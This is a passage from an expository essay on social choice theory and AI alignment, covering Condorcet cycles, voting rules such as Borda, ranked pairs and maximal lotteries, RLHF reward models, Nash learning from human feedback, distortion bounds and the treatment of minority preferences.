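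With a large electorate the chance rises to about 8.8 percent. Adding options raises it much more. In simulations with 25 voters ranking the options at random, there was no Condorcet winner 8.4 percent of the time with three options, 24.2 percent with five and 47.5 percent with ten.

Random rankings are close to a worst case for cycles, because they leave out everything voters have in common. In a spatial model that fits real ballots better, the chance of a cycle among three candidates is about 5 percent with 100 voters, 0.5 percent with 1,000 and 0.06 percent with 10,000.

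Cycles are rare in public elections. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found one in all but 13 of 1,171 ranked-choice elections. Researchers have also compared politicians three at a time, using Americans' ratings of them in national surveys between 1970 and 2004, and found cycles in 0.4 percent of cases. A summary of 37 older studies has a much higher figure, 25 cycles in 265 elections, but researchers are more likely to write about an election if it contains a cycle.

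One of the exceptions was the 2022 election for school director in Oakland, California. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) reports that, head to head, Hutchinson beat Resnick, Resnick beat Manigo, and Manigo beat Hutchinson. Manigo's margin over Hutchinson was 48 votes out of more than 22,000, so a slightly different turnout could have removed the cycle. An earlier cycle in Minneapolis might not have occurred if voters could have ranked all five candidates.

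Small or informal votes seem much less likely to have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 online polls, of which only 74 percent had one. The number of votes explains some of the difference. In an earlier count of 10,354 polls from the same website, 17 percent of those with at least 10 votes had a cycle, compared with 1.2 percent of those with at least 300.

Ties, like cycles, can leave a vote without a Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates the two causes in a large collection that includes sports results and city rankings. In 86 percent of cases, one option beat all the others. In another 8 percent, at least one option was unbeaten but tied with a rival. In the remaining 6 percent, every option lost to another. This guarantees a cycle because repeatedly moving from an option to one that beats it must eventually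 lead back to an earlier option.

The frequency of cycles in elections is a poor guide to how often an AI designer will encounter them. Most elections have a handful of candidates, and nobody has searched through thousands of possible candidates for one who would beat the current favorite. A designer trained to win votes does search for alternatives this way. If a rule has a weakness that some majority would exploit, the designer is much more likely than a rival politician to find it.

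### Votes between language models

Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows people answers from two unnamed language models and asks which is better. Its leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score s and assumes that A beats B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The model with the higher score should win more than half the votes, so scores of this kind cannot represent a cycle. If people's votes contained strong cycles, a method that allowed for cycles would predict the votes better.

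In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tried such methods on 1.8 million Arena votes covering 129 models and gained almost no predictive accuracy. The scores did get some margins wrong. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their decisive votes, although results against other models implied 60.3 percent. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as lopsided as the scores predict. Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the difference between two scores by a positive number, which changes the size of a win but never its direction. One score per model can therefore be wrong about margins without hiding any cycles. Small cycles among nearly tied models could still exist undetected, since they would hardly affect the accuracy of predictions.

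A smaller Arena sample gave a similar result. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other selected model, even though the win rates violated stricter consistency conditions.

Cycles are much easier to find when the "voters" are conflicting measures of performance. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models on a test with 57 subjects, using measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output, three at a time. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. The figure is high partly because a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle on any three measures. Still, it suggests that cycles arise easily when voters care about different things and options that do better on one tend to do worse on another.

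### Are cycles inevitable in training data?

RLHF uses people's preferences among different answers to the same prompt. Arena results average over many prompts, so they cannot show how often those preferences form cycles. Two 2025 papers by the same five researchers seem to reach opposite conclusions about how much of a problem these cycles are.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a reward model can match every majority preference among a set of responses if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They then ask how likely a cycle is when several labelers, the people who judge a model's responses, each rank the whole set. They assume that every response has a positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice at random, with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. Labelers rank independently, and the weights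 stay between fixed limits however many responses there are. With three or more labelers, the chance of at least one cycle is then at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where n is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. The chance therefore approaches certainty quickly as responses multiply.

If all the weights are equal and there are three labelers, any three responses have a 5.6 percent chance of forming a cycle. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate sets of three, and the chance that at least one set forms a cycle is about 44 percent. With 300 responses, that chance is 99.7 percent. Cycles among responses from different sets can only raise these figures.

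Even when some responses form a cycle, another response can still beat all the others, which makes it a Condorcet winner. But Liu and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three labelers, multiplying the number of responses by 100 makes a Condorcet winner roughly ten times less likely. This holds even if one response has a much larger weight than the rest, because among enough other responses there will usually be one that two of the three labelers happen to rank higher.

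These results are mainly about small panels. Under the same assumptions, a labeler prefers a response with weight 3 to one with weight 2 with probability 3/5. In a very large population, about 60 percent of people would therefore prefer the first response. The majority would always favor the response with the greater weight, so the population's preferences would contain no cycle unless some weights were equal. Cycles appear in the proof because the number of labelers stays fixed while the number of responses grows, which lets chance disagreements accumulate. Developers therefore have good reason to expect cycles when a few labelers compare many responses, but the proof does not show that the public's preferences are cyclic.

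It also describes what happens with a very large number of responses, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labelers usually rank only a few. OpenAI, for example, has asked labelers to rank four to nine responses to a prompt.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice when theorists have shown that its reward model can fail to put a Condorcet winner first. They assume that, because labels are expensive, developers have exactly one labeler compare each pair of responses, which makes each result unanimous. They prove that the reward model then gives the highest score to a Condorcet winner if there is one, and that if the comparisons produce a complete ranking without cycles, the model reproduces that ranking.

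The assumption does not make cycles rarer. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which the pairwise comparisons among three responses form a cycle, and the reward model gives all three responses the same score. Their theorem describes what a reward model does when a winner exists, while Liu and colleagues estimate how often one exists, so both results can be true.

"Majority" also means little when only one person has voted on each pair. Suppose 60 percent of the public prefers a certain response to each of nine alternatives, which makes it the public's Condorcet winner. If a different, randomly chosen person judges each of its nine comparisons, it will win all nine only about 1 percent of the time. When it loses one, the reward model may rank another response first, which agrees perfectly with its data but not with the public. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the consistency largely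 incidental, a result of limited budgets. For prompts with several labelers per pair, they recommend reducing each comparison to its majority result before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already do this.

Having more labelers compare each pair of answers would help show how common cycles are. If many people compared the same few answers to the same prompt, researchers could tell whether a cycle reflects the public's preferences or appears only because the panel was too small.

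## Picking a winner from many pairwise votes

A group that knows the result of every pairwise vote still needs a method to turn those results into one choice. If there is a Condorcet winner, all but one of the methods below pick it. If there is a cycle, any option the group picks will lose to another, so every method must overrule some majority or leave the choice to chance. The earlier cycle among three fund-sharing rules, with groups holding 30, 40 and 30 percent of the votes, shows how the methods differ.

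| Vote | Result | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins, 60 to 40 | 20 points |
| B against C | B wins, 70 to 30 | 40 points |
| C against A | C wins, 70 to 30 | 40 points |

### Counting wins

Copeland's rule chooses the option that beats the most others in head-to-head votes. Here A, B and C each beat one other option, so they tie. Adding the equal split to the list doesn't break the tie, because all three beat it.

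The rule always picks a Condorcet winner when one exists, since no other option can match one that wins every pairwise vote. It ignores the margin of each victory, which is sensible if the margins mean little, for instance when only a few people voted on each pair. But this means a one-vote win counts as much as a unanimous one, and the options in a three-way cycle tie.

### Dropping the weakest majority

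Ranked pairs, a method by the economist Nicolaus Tideman, does use the margins. It takes the majority results in order, from the largest margin to the smallest, and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept:

1. B over C, by 40 points: keep.
2. C over A, by 40 points: keep.
3. A over B, by 20 points: drop, because B already ranks above A by way of C.

The remaining results rank the rules B, C, A, so B wins. Taking the two tied 40-point results in the other order gives the same ranking.

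The obvious objection to choosing B is that 60 percent of voters prefer A. *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) describes how to answer such an objection by finding a chain of majorities that leads from the winner back to the challenger, each at least as large as the challenger's majority over the winner. Here 70 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer C to A. Anyone who thinks a 60 percent majority is reason enough to replace B with A has a stronger reason to replace A with C, and then C with B. An option is "immune" if every objection to it can be answered this way, and every election has at least one immune option. In this example only B is immune, because the chains from A to C and from C to B both rely on A's 60 percent majority over B, which is too small to answer a 70 percent objection.

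Several other methods also choose only immune options. Döring and colleagues' method, River, works like ranked pairs but also skips any result against an option that already has a recorded defeat. This leaves exactly one chain from the winner to each loser, so the answer to a complaint is easy to find. With 14 options, River keeps 13 results, while ranked pairs can keep up to 91.

### Adding up vote shares

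Borda's points system gives two points for a first place and one for a second. With 100 voters, A gets 90 points, B 110 and C 100, so B wins again.

Adding each option's percentages from its two head-to-head votes gives the same totals: 60 + 30 for A, 40 + 70 for B and 30 + 70 for C. Dividing by two gives Borda scores of 45, 55 and 50 percent. An option's Borda score is therefore its expected vote share against a rival drawn at random from the list.

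Ranked pairs and Borda both choose B, but for different reasons. Ranked pairs chooses B because the majority against it is the smallest, and Borda because B has the best average result. The two rules disagree in the earlier example of five voters, where three rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Copeland's rule and ranked pairs choose A, which beats both rivals. Borda chooses B by 7 to 6, even though a majority prefers A, because B gets 5 votes against C and 2 against A, while A gets 3 against each rival.

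B's supporters can point out that nobody ranks it last, while two of the five rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broad acceptability, and note the standard criticism that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. A's supporters can reply that B leads only because of its votes against C, which nobody proposes to choose.

The two sides disagree about whether those votes are relevant to comparing A and B. The two voters who prefer B to A rank C between those options, while the three who prefer A rank A and B next to each other. If a wider gap in the ranking means a stronger preference, Borda includes information that the majority vote leaves out. But the gap also depends on which other options are on the list, so it is a crude measure of strength.

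### Choosing by lot

When pairwise votes form a cycle, a maximal lottery gives each option in the cycle a probability of winning instead of naming a single winner. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin in the vote between the other two. In the 30/40/30 example, the margin is 40 points between B and C, 40 between A and C, and 20 between A and B, so A wins with probability 40 percent, B with 40 percent and C with 20 percent.

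We can check that nothing beats this lottery by comparing it with each option in turn. For each comparison, the table shows the chance of drawing A, B and C multiplied by the margin each has over that option.

| Rival | A's part | B's part | C's part | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 × 0 | 0.4 × (−20) | 0.2 × 40 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 × 20 | 0.4 × 0 | 0.2 × (−40) | 0 |
| C | 0.4 × (−40) | 0.4 × 40 | 0.2 × 0 | 0 |
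| Equal split | 0.4 × 20 | 0.4 × 40 | 0.2 × 40 | 32 |

No other lottery can beat the maximal lottery either, because its result against another lottery is an average of its results against that lottery's options. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) make the main case for maximal lotteries in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, starting from two requirements. First, if two separate electorates would each accept a certain lottery, the combined electorate should accept it too. Second, adding variants of one option should not change the chances of the others. They prove that no non-random method meets both requirements and that, under some technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only method that does. Borda's system meets the first requirement but can reject a Condorcet winner, and non-random methods that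 always choose a Condorcet winner violate the first requirement. Brandl and colleagues therefore offer maximal lotteries as one way to settle the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Their proof describes electorates by the fraction of voters with each ranking, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends it to a finite number of individual voters.

### How a reward model counts votes

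Developers who use RLHF may not think of themselves as running an election, but their standard method is a voting rule. From comparisons in which someone prefers one response, y⁺, to another, y⁻, they fit a reward model r, which gives every response a score, by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss:

L(r) = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))))

The sum runs over all comparisons. Each term is close to zero if the preferred response scores much higher than the other, and it grows steadily as the other response's score rises above the preferred one's.

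Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this method ranks responses by their Borda scores if the data are unlimited and the model can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

The proof is short. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer response y to response z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so that σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the share that the model predicts. Calculus shows that a small increase in r(y) changes the loss in proportion to the average, over all z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). At the minimum this average must be zero, so for every response y:

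average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, if each response counts as tying with itself. The left-hand side is the same strictly increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

If A, B and C were three responses with the vote shares above, the best fit would give B a score of about 0.13, C a score of 0 and A a score of −0.13. These scores reproduce each response's average result, but they predict that A would get 43 percent against B, when it gets 60 percent.

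The average also depends on which responses the developers compare. Suppose they draw A and B 45 percent of the time each and C only 10 percent. The Borda scores become 52.5 percent for A, 50 for C and 47.5 for B. B, the previous winner, now comes last, although nobody has changed their mind. Choosing which responses to show labelers can therefore change the result, much as choosing the candidates on a ballot can.

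The conflicting "voters" can also be conflicting instructions to labelers. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which labelers judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels. Training on both gave 25.1 percent, presumably because harmful answers often got enough helpfulness "votes" to win. When the researchers instead trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of that range, the figure fell to 13.4 percent, and the model was only slightly worse at recognizing helpful answers.

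### Labels that record only the majority

If developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training, P(y, z) is 1 when y wins and 0 when it loses, so the average of P is the fraction of rivals that y beats. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's rule.

In the five-voter example, this change puts A first, respecting the majority. In the 30/40/30 example, it gives all three responses the same score. It also discards the size of each majority, so a 51 to 49 win gets the same credit as a 99 to 1 win. If the verdicts contain no cycle, the loss keeps falling as the scores move farther apart, so the fit needs a small penalty on large scores to converge.

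### A reward model that overrules everyone

Borda's system always satisfies unanimity, which means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. But the theorem about reward models assumes that each response can have any score. Real reward models have to score responses that no labeler has seen, so they calculate scores from a response's features, and changing one score changes many others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that standard training can then fail basic requirements of social choice, including unanimity.

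Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, using an example with only one voter. In the version below, the feature names and exact numbers are invented. The voter's value for a response is its accuracy plus a tenth of its detail.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
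| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The voter ranks the responses X, Z, Y. The reward model also gives each feature a weight, but the squares of its two weights must add up to 1. Putting nearly all the weight on detail separates X from both other responses by about a full point, which lowers the loss on two of the three comparisons. Y and Z are so similar that no permitted weights could separate them by more than 0.015, so that comparison hardly affects the fit. The best fit therefore relies on detail and scores Z below Y, even though the only voter prefers Z.

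Real reward models may have no such explicit limit on their weights, but disagreement among voters has a similar effect. Training penalizes a large gap between two scores if some voters prefer the lower-scored response. This keeps the scores close together, so the model again fits some comparisons better than others.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that using a more flexible model is not a complete solution. For polynomials of any fixed degree, there is a set of responses and three voters for which training reverses a unanimous preference. They prove the same for neural networks with a single hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, within suitable limits on the weights, and conjecture that it holds for much larger networks. The proofs rely on specially constructed cases, so they don't show how often the failure happens in practice. Unanimity is also rare among large numbers of people.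 Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with training in which the "voters" are a few written principles, where a response could get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

Changing the data looks more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy treat the difference between two responses as an arrow with a direction and a length. A linear reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, every arrow has the same length, and at least two voters want different things. Covering all directions evenly is not enough without equal lengths. Developers can rescale the arrows to equal length fairly easily, and in the example above this is just enough to put Z ahead of Y. To cover all directions evenly, they may have to reweight their comparisons or collect more.

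Even with these ideal data, a linear reward model can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy are not sure this is a fault. If voters form two camps, a model that follows the majority has to switch completely from one camp's view to the other's when a few people change sides, and developers may prefer something in between. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the standard way of fitting a linear model with an algorithm that violates both unanimity and majority rankings less often, on real and synthetic data.

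### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers can also compare responses without scoring each one. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first to the second. Because the model compares pairs, it can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With enough data, its estimates also do not depend on how often each response appeared in training.

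They then set up a game in which two players each choose a policy, meaning the probabilities with which a language model gives each possible response. A player's payoff is the chance that a person would prefer a response drawn from their policy to one drawn from the opponent's. The aim is to find the policy that does best against its most damaging opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum, over all opponents π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

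The game is symmetric, so this policy wins at least half the time against any policy, and it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) that the policy is a maximal lottery, assuming that people who are indifferent choose at random. A model trained perfectly on the 30/40/30 votes would answer A 40 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C 20 percent.

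The practical training loop repeats five steps:

1. The current model writes a response y to a prompt.
2. A blend of the current model and the original, untrained one supplies a rival response y′.
3. The preference model estimates P(y ≻ y′).
4. The computer calculates P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ × log(π(y)/μ(y)), where π(y) and μ(y) are the probabilities of y under the current and original models.
5. An update makes y more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

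The term with τ is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a larger τ keeps the two closer together.

A model that trains only against its latest version, rather than the blended rival, may circle the equilibrium, like the designer that kept winning votes and ended up where it started. Averaging past versions solves this but requires storing them. Munos and colleagues prove that with the blended rival, the latest model itself approaches the equilibrium in a simplified setting where training can adjust the probability of each response separately. Their bound on the remaining gap is inversely proportional to the number of steps. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also finds a possible instability in simple self-play and adds a stabilizing step.

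However, the penalty changes the game, so its equilibrium is no longer exactly the maximal lottery. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this bias as unavoidable in methods that rely on a penalty. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the penalty is weakened, the losses a standard method incurs while learning can grow exponentially, because the model tries too few different responses. The paper proposes a version of the method that explores deliberately.

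Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium also reflects a divided public better than a single winner does. Suppose the three groups had 34, 33 and 33 voters. Borda would choose A. If one voter moved from Group 1 to Group 2, Borda would choose B, and a model trained hard on the scores would switch all its answers. The maximal lottery's probabilities for A, B and C would change only from 34, 32 and 34 percent to 34, 34 and 32 percent.

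### What Nash learning has achieved

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether trained models behave as the theory predicts. They had a small language model name a favorite color and trained it on 2,048 comparisons by simulated voters. When the voters had the preferences from the five-voter example, RLHF produced a model that nearly always gave the Borda winner, and a Nash method produced one that nearly always gave the majority's choice. When the least popular color was removed, RLHF also switched to the majority's choice. When the voters' preferences formed an even cycle, the Nash model gave each color about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one arbitrarily. Both methods matched the theory's predictions, at least with three possible answers.

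Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarizing text, with a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred their best variant to an RLHF model 59.8 percent of the time. A model trained by pure self-play won 48.9 percent of its comparisons with the RLHF model, and one trained only against the original model won 14.8 percent. That last model also did worse against the original than any other trained model did, so its narrow choice of opponent can't fully explain its poor results. The team did not tune the methods carefully and says it aimed to show that Nash learning can work, not that it is better than RLHF.

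Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, report larger gains from a related method called Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, rated them along with an answer of its own. The model then trained on pairs of answers with clearly different ratings. On a standard test that corrects for answer length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 percent, and a Mistral model's rose from 6.8 to 18.4 percent.

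These figures provide little evidence about cycles, though, because GPT-4o rated each answer on a single scale, and such ratings cannot form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical method's guarantees do not carry over to the practical one. GPT-4o was also both the teacher and the judge, and leaving its answers out of training was one of several changes that each lowered performance by 6 to 10 percentage points. The improvement may therefore come more from learning from a stronger model than from the search for an equilibrium.

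### Lotteries for lasting rules

A chatbot can easily follow a maximal lottery, because it draws a new response for each conversation. But a tax rule or a way of sharing a fund has to last long enough for people to plan around it. Brandl and colleagues think lotteries are more acceptable for small, repeated decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch, than for a presidential election. They add that the percentages could represent shares of time or of a budget instead of chances.

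With shares of time, the three groups would rotate their rules, perhaps using A for four years out of ten, B for four and C for two. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes a way to do this for frequent decisions without counting all the votes. An urn holds many balls, each labeled with an option. In each round, a random voter draws two balls and picks the option they prefer, which becomes the decision for that round. The voter relabels the losing ball to match the winner and returns both. Occasionally, someone gives a random ball a random label, so that no option disappears for good. If the urn is large enough, the share of rounds that each option wins approaches a maximal lottery, and voters can join, leave or change their minds during the process.

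In the fund example, however, Groups 2 and 3, with 70 percent of the votes, would both do better under a permanent equal split than under rotation. Over the ten years, rotation would give Group 1 an average of 40 percent of the fund, Group 2 an average of 32 percent and Group 3 an average of 28 percent. The lottery still beats the equal split by 32 points because that margin comes from comparing the equal split with whichever rule is in force. Groups 2 and 3 each prefer the rule in force 60 percent of the time, but they get nothing the other 40 percent of the time. Pairwise votes record how often people win but not how much they win, so a majority may reject a maximal lottery once it votes on the rotation as a whole. Using the percentages as budget shares, with rule A dividing 40 percent of the fund and so on, would produce the same averages every year and the same objection.

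Rotation also affects behavior. If a rule's benefits take time to appear, as they did with sanctions in Valencia, changing it too soon brings only the drawbacks. People who know the schedule can also plan around it, as the AI Economist's high earners did to avoid tax.

A single draw avoids these problems, but its results do not average out over time. Each of the three rules leaves one group with nothing, and whichever rule is drawn, at least 60 percent of voters would prefer another one on the list, so the groups would have to agree beforehand not to vote again. The vote-weighted draw in the Democratic AI study was a different kind of lottery, since a maximal lottery would always have chosen a rule that won three of the four votes.

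A method such as ranked pairs, with a fixed way to break ties, is usually more practical for a lasting institution. It cannot be perfectly fair, because any method that must name a winner without using chance has to favor one option or one voter. Döring and colleagues illustrate this with two options and an evenly divided electorate. Favoring the existing rule avoids the disruption of switching but protects that rule regardless of its merits. The group could instead put the options in a random order before anyone votes and use that order to break ties. In the 30/40/30 example, ranked pairs would never need that order. With three groups of equal size, all three margins would be the same, and the order alone would decide which rule wins.

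## Strength of preference and the treatment of minorities

A pairwise vote records which option each person prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform that would raise the welfare of 51 of them by 1 unit each and lower the welfare of the other 49 by 2 units each. If they all vote in their own interest, the reform passes. The winners gain 51 units and the losers lose 98, so total welfare falls by 47.

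If the 51 instead stood to gain 2 units each and the 49 to lose 1 each, the vote would be the same, but the reform would raise total welfare by 53. Nobody could distinguish the two cases from the ballots alone.

In the first case a bargain could prevent the loss. If the 49 each gave up 1.5 units to stop the reform, they would be better off than under it, and each of the 51 would receive 1.44 units, more than the reform gives them. But this bargain requires people to be able to transfer benefits and enforce promises, which a ballot does not let them do.

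### When the majority and total welfare agree

Let p be the share of voters who gain from a reform, g their average gain, and l the average loss of everyone else. The average change in welfare is

p × g − (1 − p) × l

which is positive when p/(1 − p) is greater than l/g. The reform wins a majority when p/(1 − p) is greater than 1. The two tests coincide if g equals l, so a majority vote picks the option with the higher total welfare whenever the average stakes are the same on both sides. Individual stakes can still vary widely within each side.

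When the average gain and average loss differ, a large majority is better evidence than a small one that a reform raises total welfare. A reform with 51 percent support raises total welfare only if the average loss is less than 1.04 times the average gain. With 75 percent support, the limit is three times the average gain, and with 90 percent, it is nine times.

These sums require a common scale for different people's gains. In the fund game with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, if everyone contributes everything, moving from the proportional rule to an equal split gives each tail player 2.4 more coins and the head player 7.2 fewer, so the total number of coins doesn't change. Total welfare rises if a coin is worth more to someone who started with 4, but somebody has to decide how much more it is worth. A majority vote avoids that decision by treating everyone's stake as equal, which is a reasonable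 default when nobody has better information.

### How bad a voting rule can get

Theorists use a voting rule's distortion to measure how much welfare it can lose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare of the outcome the rule chooses. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the best welfare possible, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

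Without further assumptions, the distortion of majority rule has no upper limit. If 51 people value option A at 0.01 and B at 0, while 49 value B at 1 and A at 0, the majority picks A, even though B would have produced about 96 times as much welfare. The ratio grows without limit as the strength of the majority's preference approaches zero.

The result is much better if voters and options have positions in a space and each voter prefers closer options. The total distance from the voters to a Condorcet winner, W, is then at most three times the total distance to the best option, O. At least half the voters are at least as close to W as to O. For each of them, the distance between W and O is at most twice their own distance to O. The other voters may be farther from W than from O, but by no more than the distance between W and O. This second group is no larger than the first, so its extra distance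 adds up to at most twice the electorate's total distance to O. Adding this to the total distance to O gives the factor of three.

In an example that comes close to this limit, W and O are two units apart, with 49 voters at O and 51 halfway between, very slightly nearer to W. The majority chooses W, whose total distance from the voters is about 149, compared with about 51 for O.

But distance is a poor model for dividing money. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out that if two people both like one option and one of them also likes a second, the model implies that the other must like it too. This fails in the earlier cycle among three fund-sharing rules, where Groups 1 and 3 both do well under rule A and Group 3 does even better under rule C, but Group 1 gets nothing from C.

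### What AI developers can learn from comparisons

Gölz and colleagues assume that people's choices are partly random. Each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, and chooses an answer worth u to them over one worth v with probability σ(β(u − v)), where σ is the logistic function and β sets how reliably choices follow values. This randomness means that vote shares contain some information about strength of preference, because people who barely care choose almost at random, while those who care a lot nearly always choose the answer they prefer.

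They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

and that Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats, achieves exactly this. For standard RLHF without any limit on how far the model may change, their upper bound is the square of the same number. They also show that RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

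| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An example with β equal to 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose about 20 percent of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group chooses A over any given rival 99.3 percent of the time and the second group does so 38 percent of the time, so the combined vote splits evenly. The other answers also tie with each other. A is worth 0.2 on average and each other answer 0.08, but because every pair of answers ties, a voting method can only pick A by luck.

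The proof for Nash learning is short. In any comparison, a person's chance of choosing the first answer exceeds one half by at most β(u/4 − kv), where u and v are the person's values for the first and second answers and k = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest welfare. Averaging over people and answers therefore gives 0 ≤ W/4 − kW*, where W is the Nash policy's average value and W* is the highest-welfare policy's. So W*/W is at most 1/(4k), which equals the bound above.

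### Is RLHF a decent utilitarian?

In practice, developers keep a model close to its original version during training. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same.

The following example illustrates their construction with invented numbers and β equal to 10. Nearly everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Two people in 10,000 value B at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Almost all the comparisons in the data are against C, which nearly always wins. Because of those two people, B does slightly better against C than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. If the original model hardly ever writes C, training cannot make C common without changing the model too much, so it promotes B instead of A, even though A is worth about 500 times as much on average.

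*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, 2026) replies that "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner". The paper traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to write. In the example, C dominates the comparisons but is almost absent from the model's output. The paper proves that when the two distributions match, RLHF with a cap on rewards has a distortion proportional to β, the best possible up to a constant factor. In a representative case with a mismatch, the distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

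The two papers are consistent, since Gölz and colleagues said that their exponential result relied on a large mismatch and left the matched case open. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers should be close to the matched case, but those who reuse comparisons of other models' answers may not be. The constant factor still matters, because Gölz and colleagues' lower bound of about β for RLHF also holds when the distributions match.

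### The tyranny of the majority

A minority can have grounds for complaint even when a decision raises total welfare. If 51 people gain 3 units each and 49 lose 2, the total rises by 55, but the 49 may reasonably object if they bear the loss every time. If the same 51 people always vote together, they win every vote. The votes still satisfy all of May's conditions, but the Rae–Taylor argument no longer helps, because the other 49 cannot expect to win later votes.

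The majority may also take what the minority has, not just ignore its preferences. Ordinary politics limits this to some extent, because coalitions shift and somebody has to think of each scheme and defend it in public. An AI designer trained to win elections would search through thousands of schemes for one that wins. If it needs only 51 of 100 votes, it has reason to move coins from the other 49 people to those 51, unless losing the minority's cooperation would cost more. This is an inference from the training target, but it makes the old objection to majority rule harder to dismiss for machine-designed rules than for human-designed ones.

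Training can also lead language models to neglect minorities. Getzen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, attribute this to the penalty that keeps a model close to its original version, and warn that in extreme cases training can virtually disregard minority preferences. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two answers, and the original model gives the more popular one 90 percent of the time. Standard training with a penalty of weight 1 multiplies the model's original odds of 9 to 1 by the public's odds of 3 to 2, so the trained model gives the less popular answer only 7 percent of the time. Getzen and colleagues propose a different penalty that would make the model reproduce the 60/40 split.

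### The Moral Machine and the averaged voter
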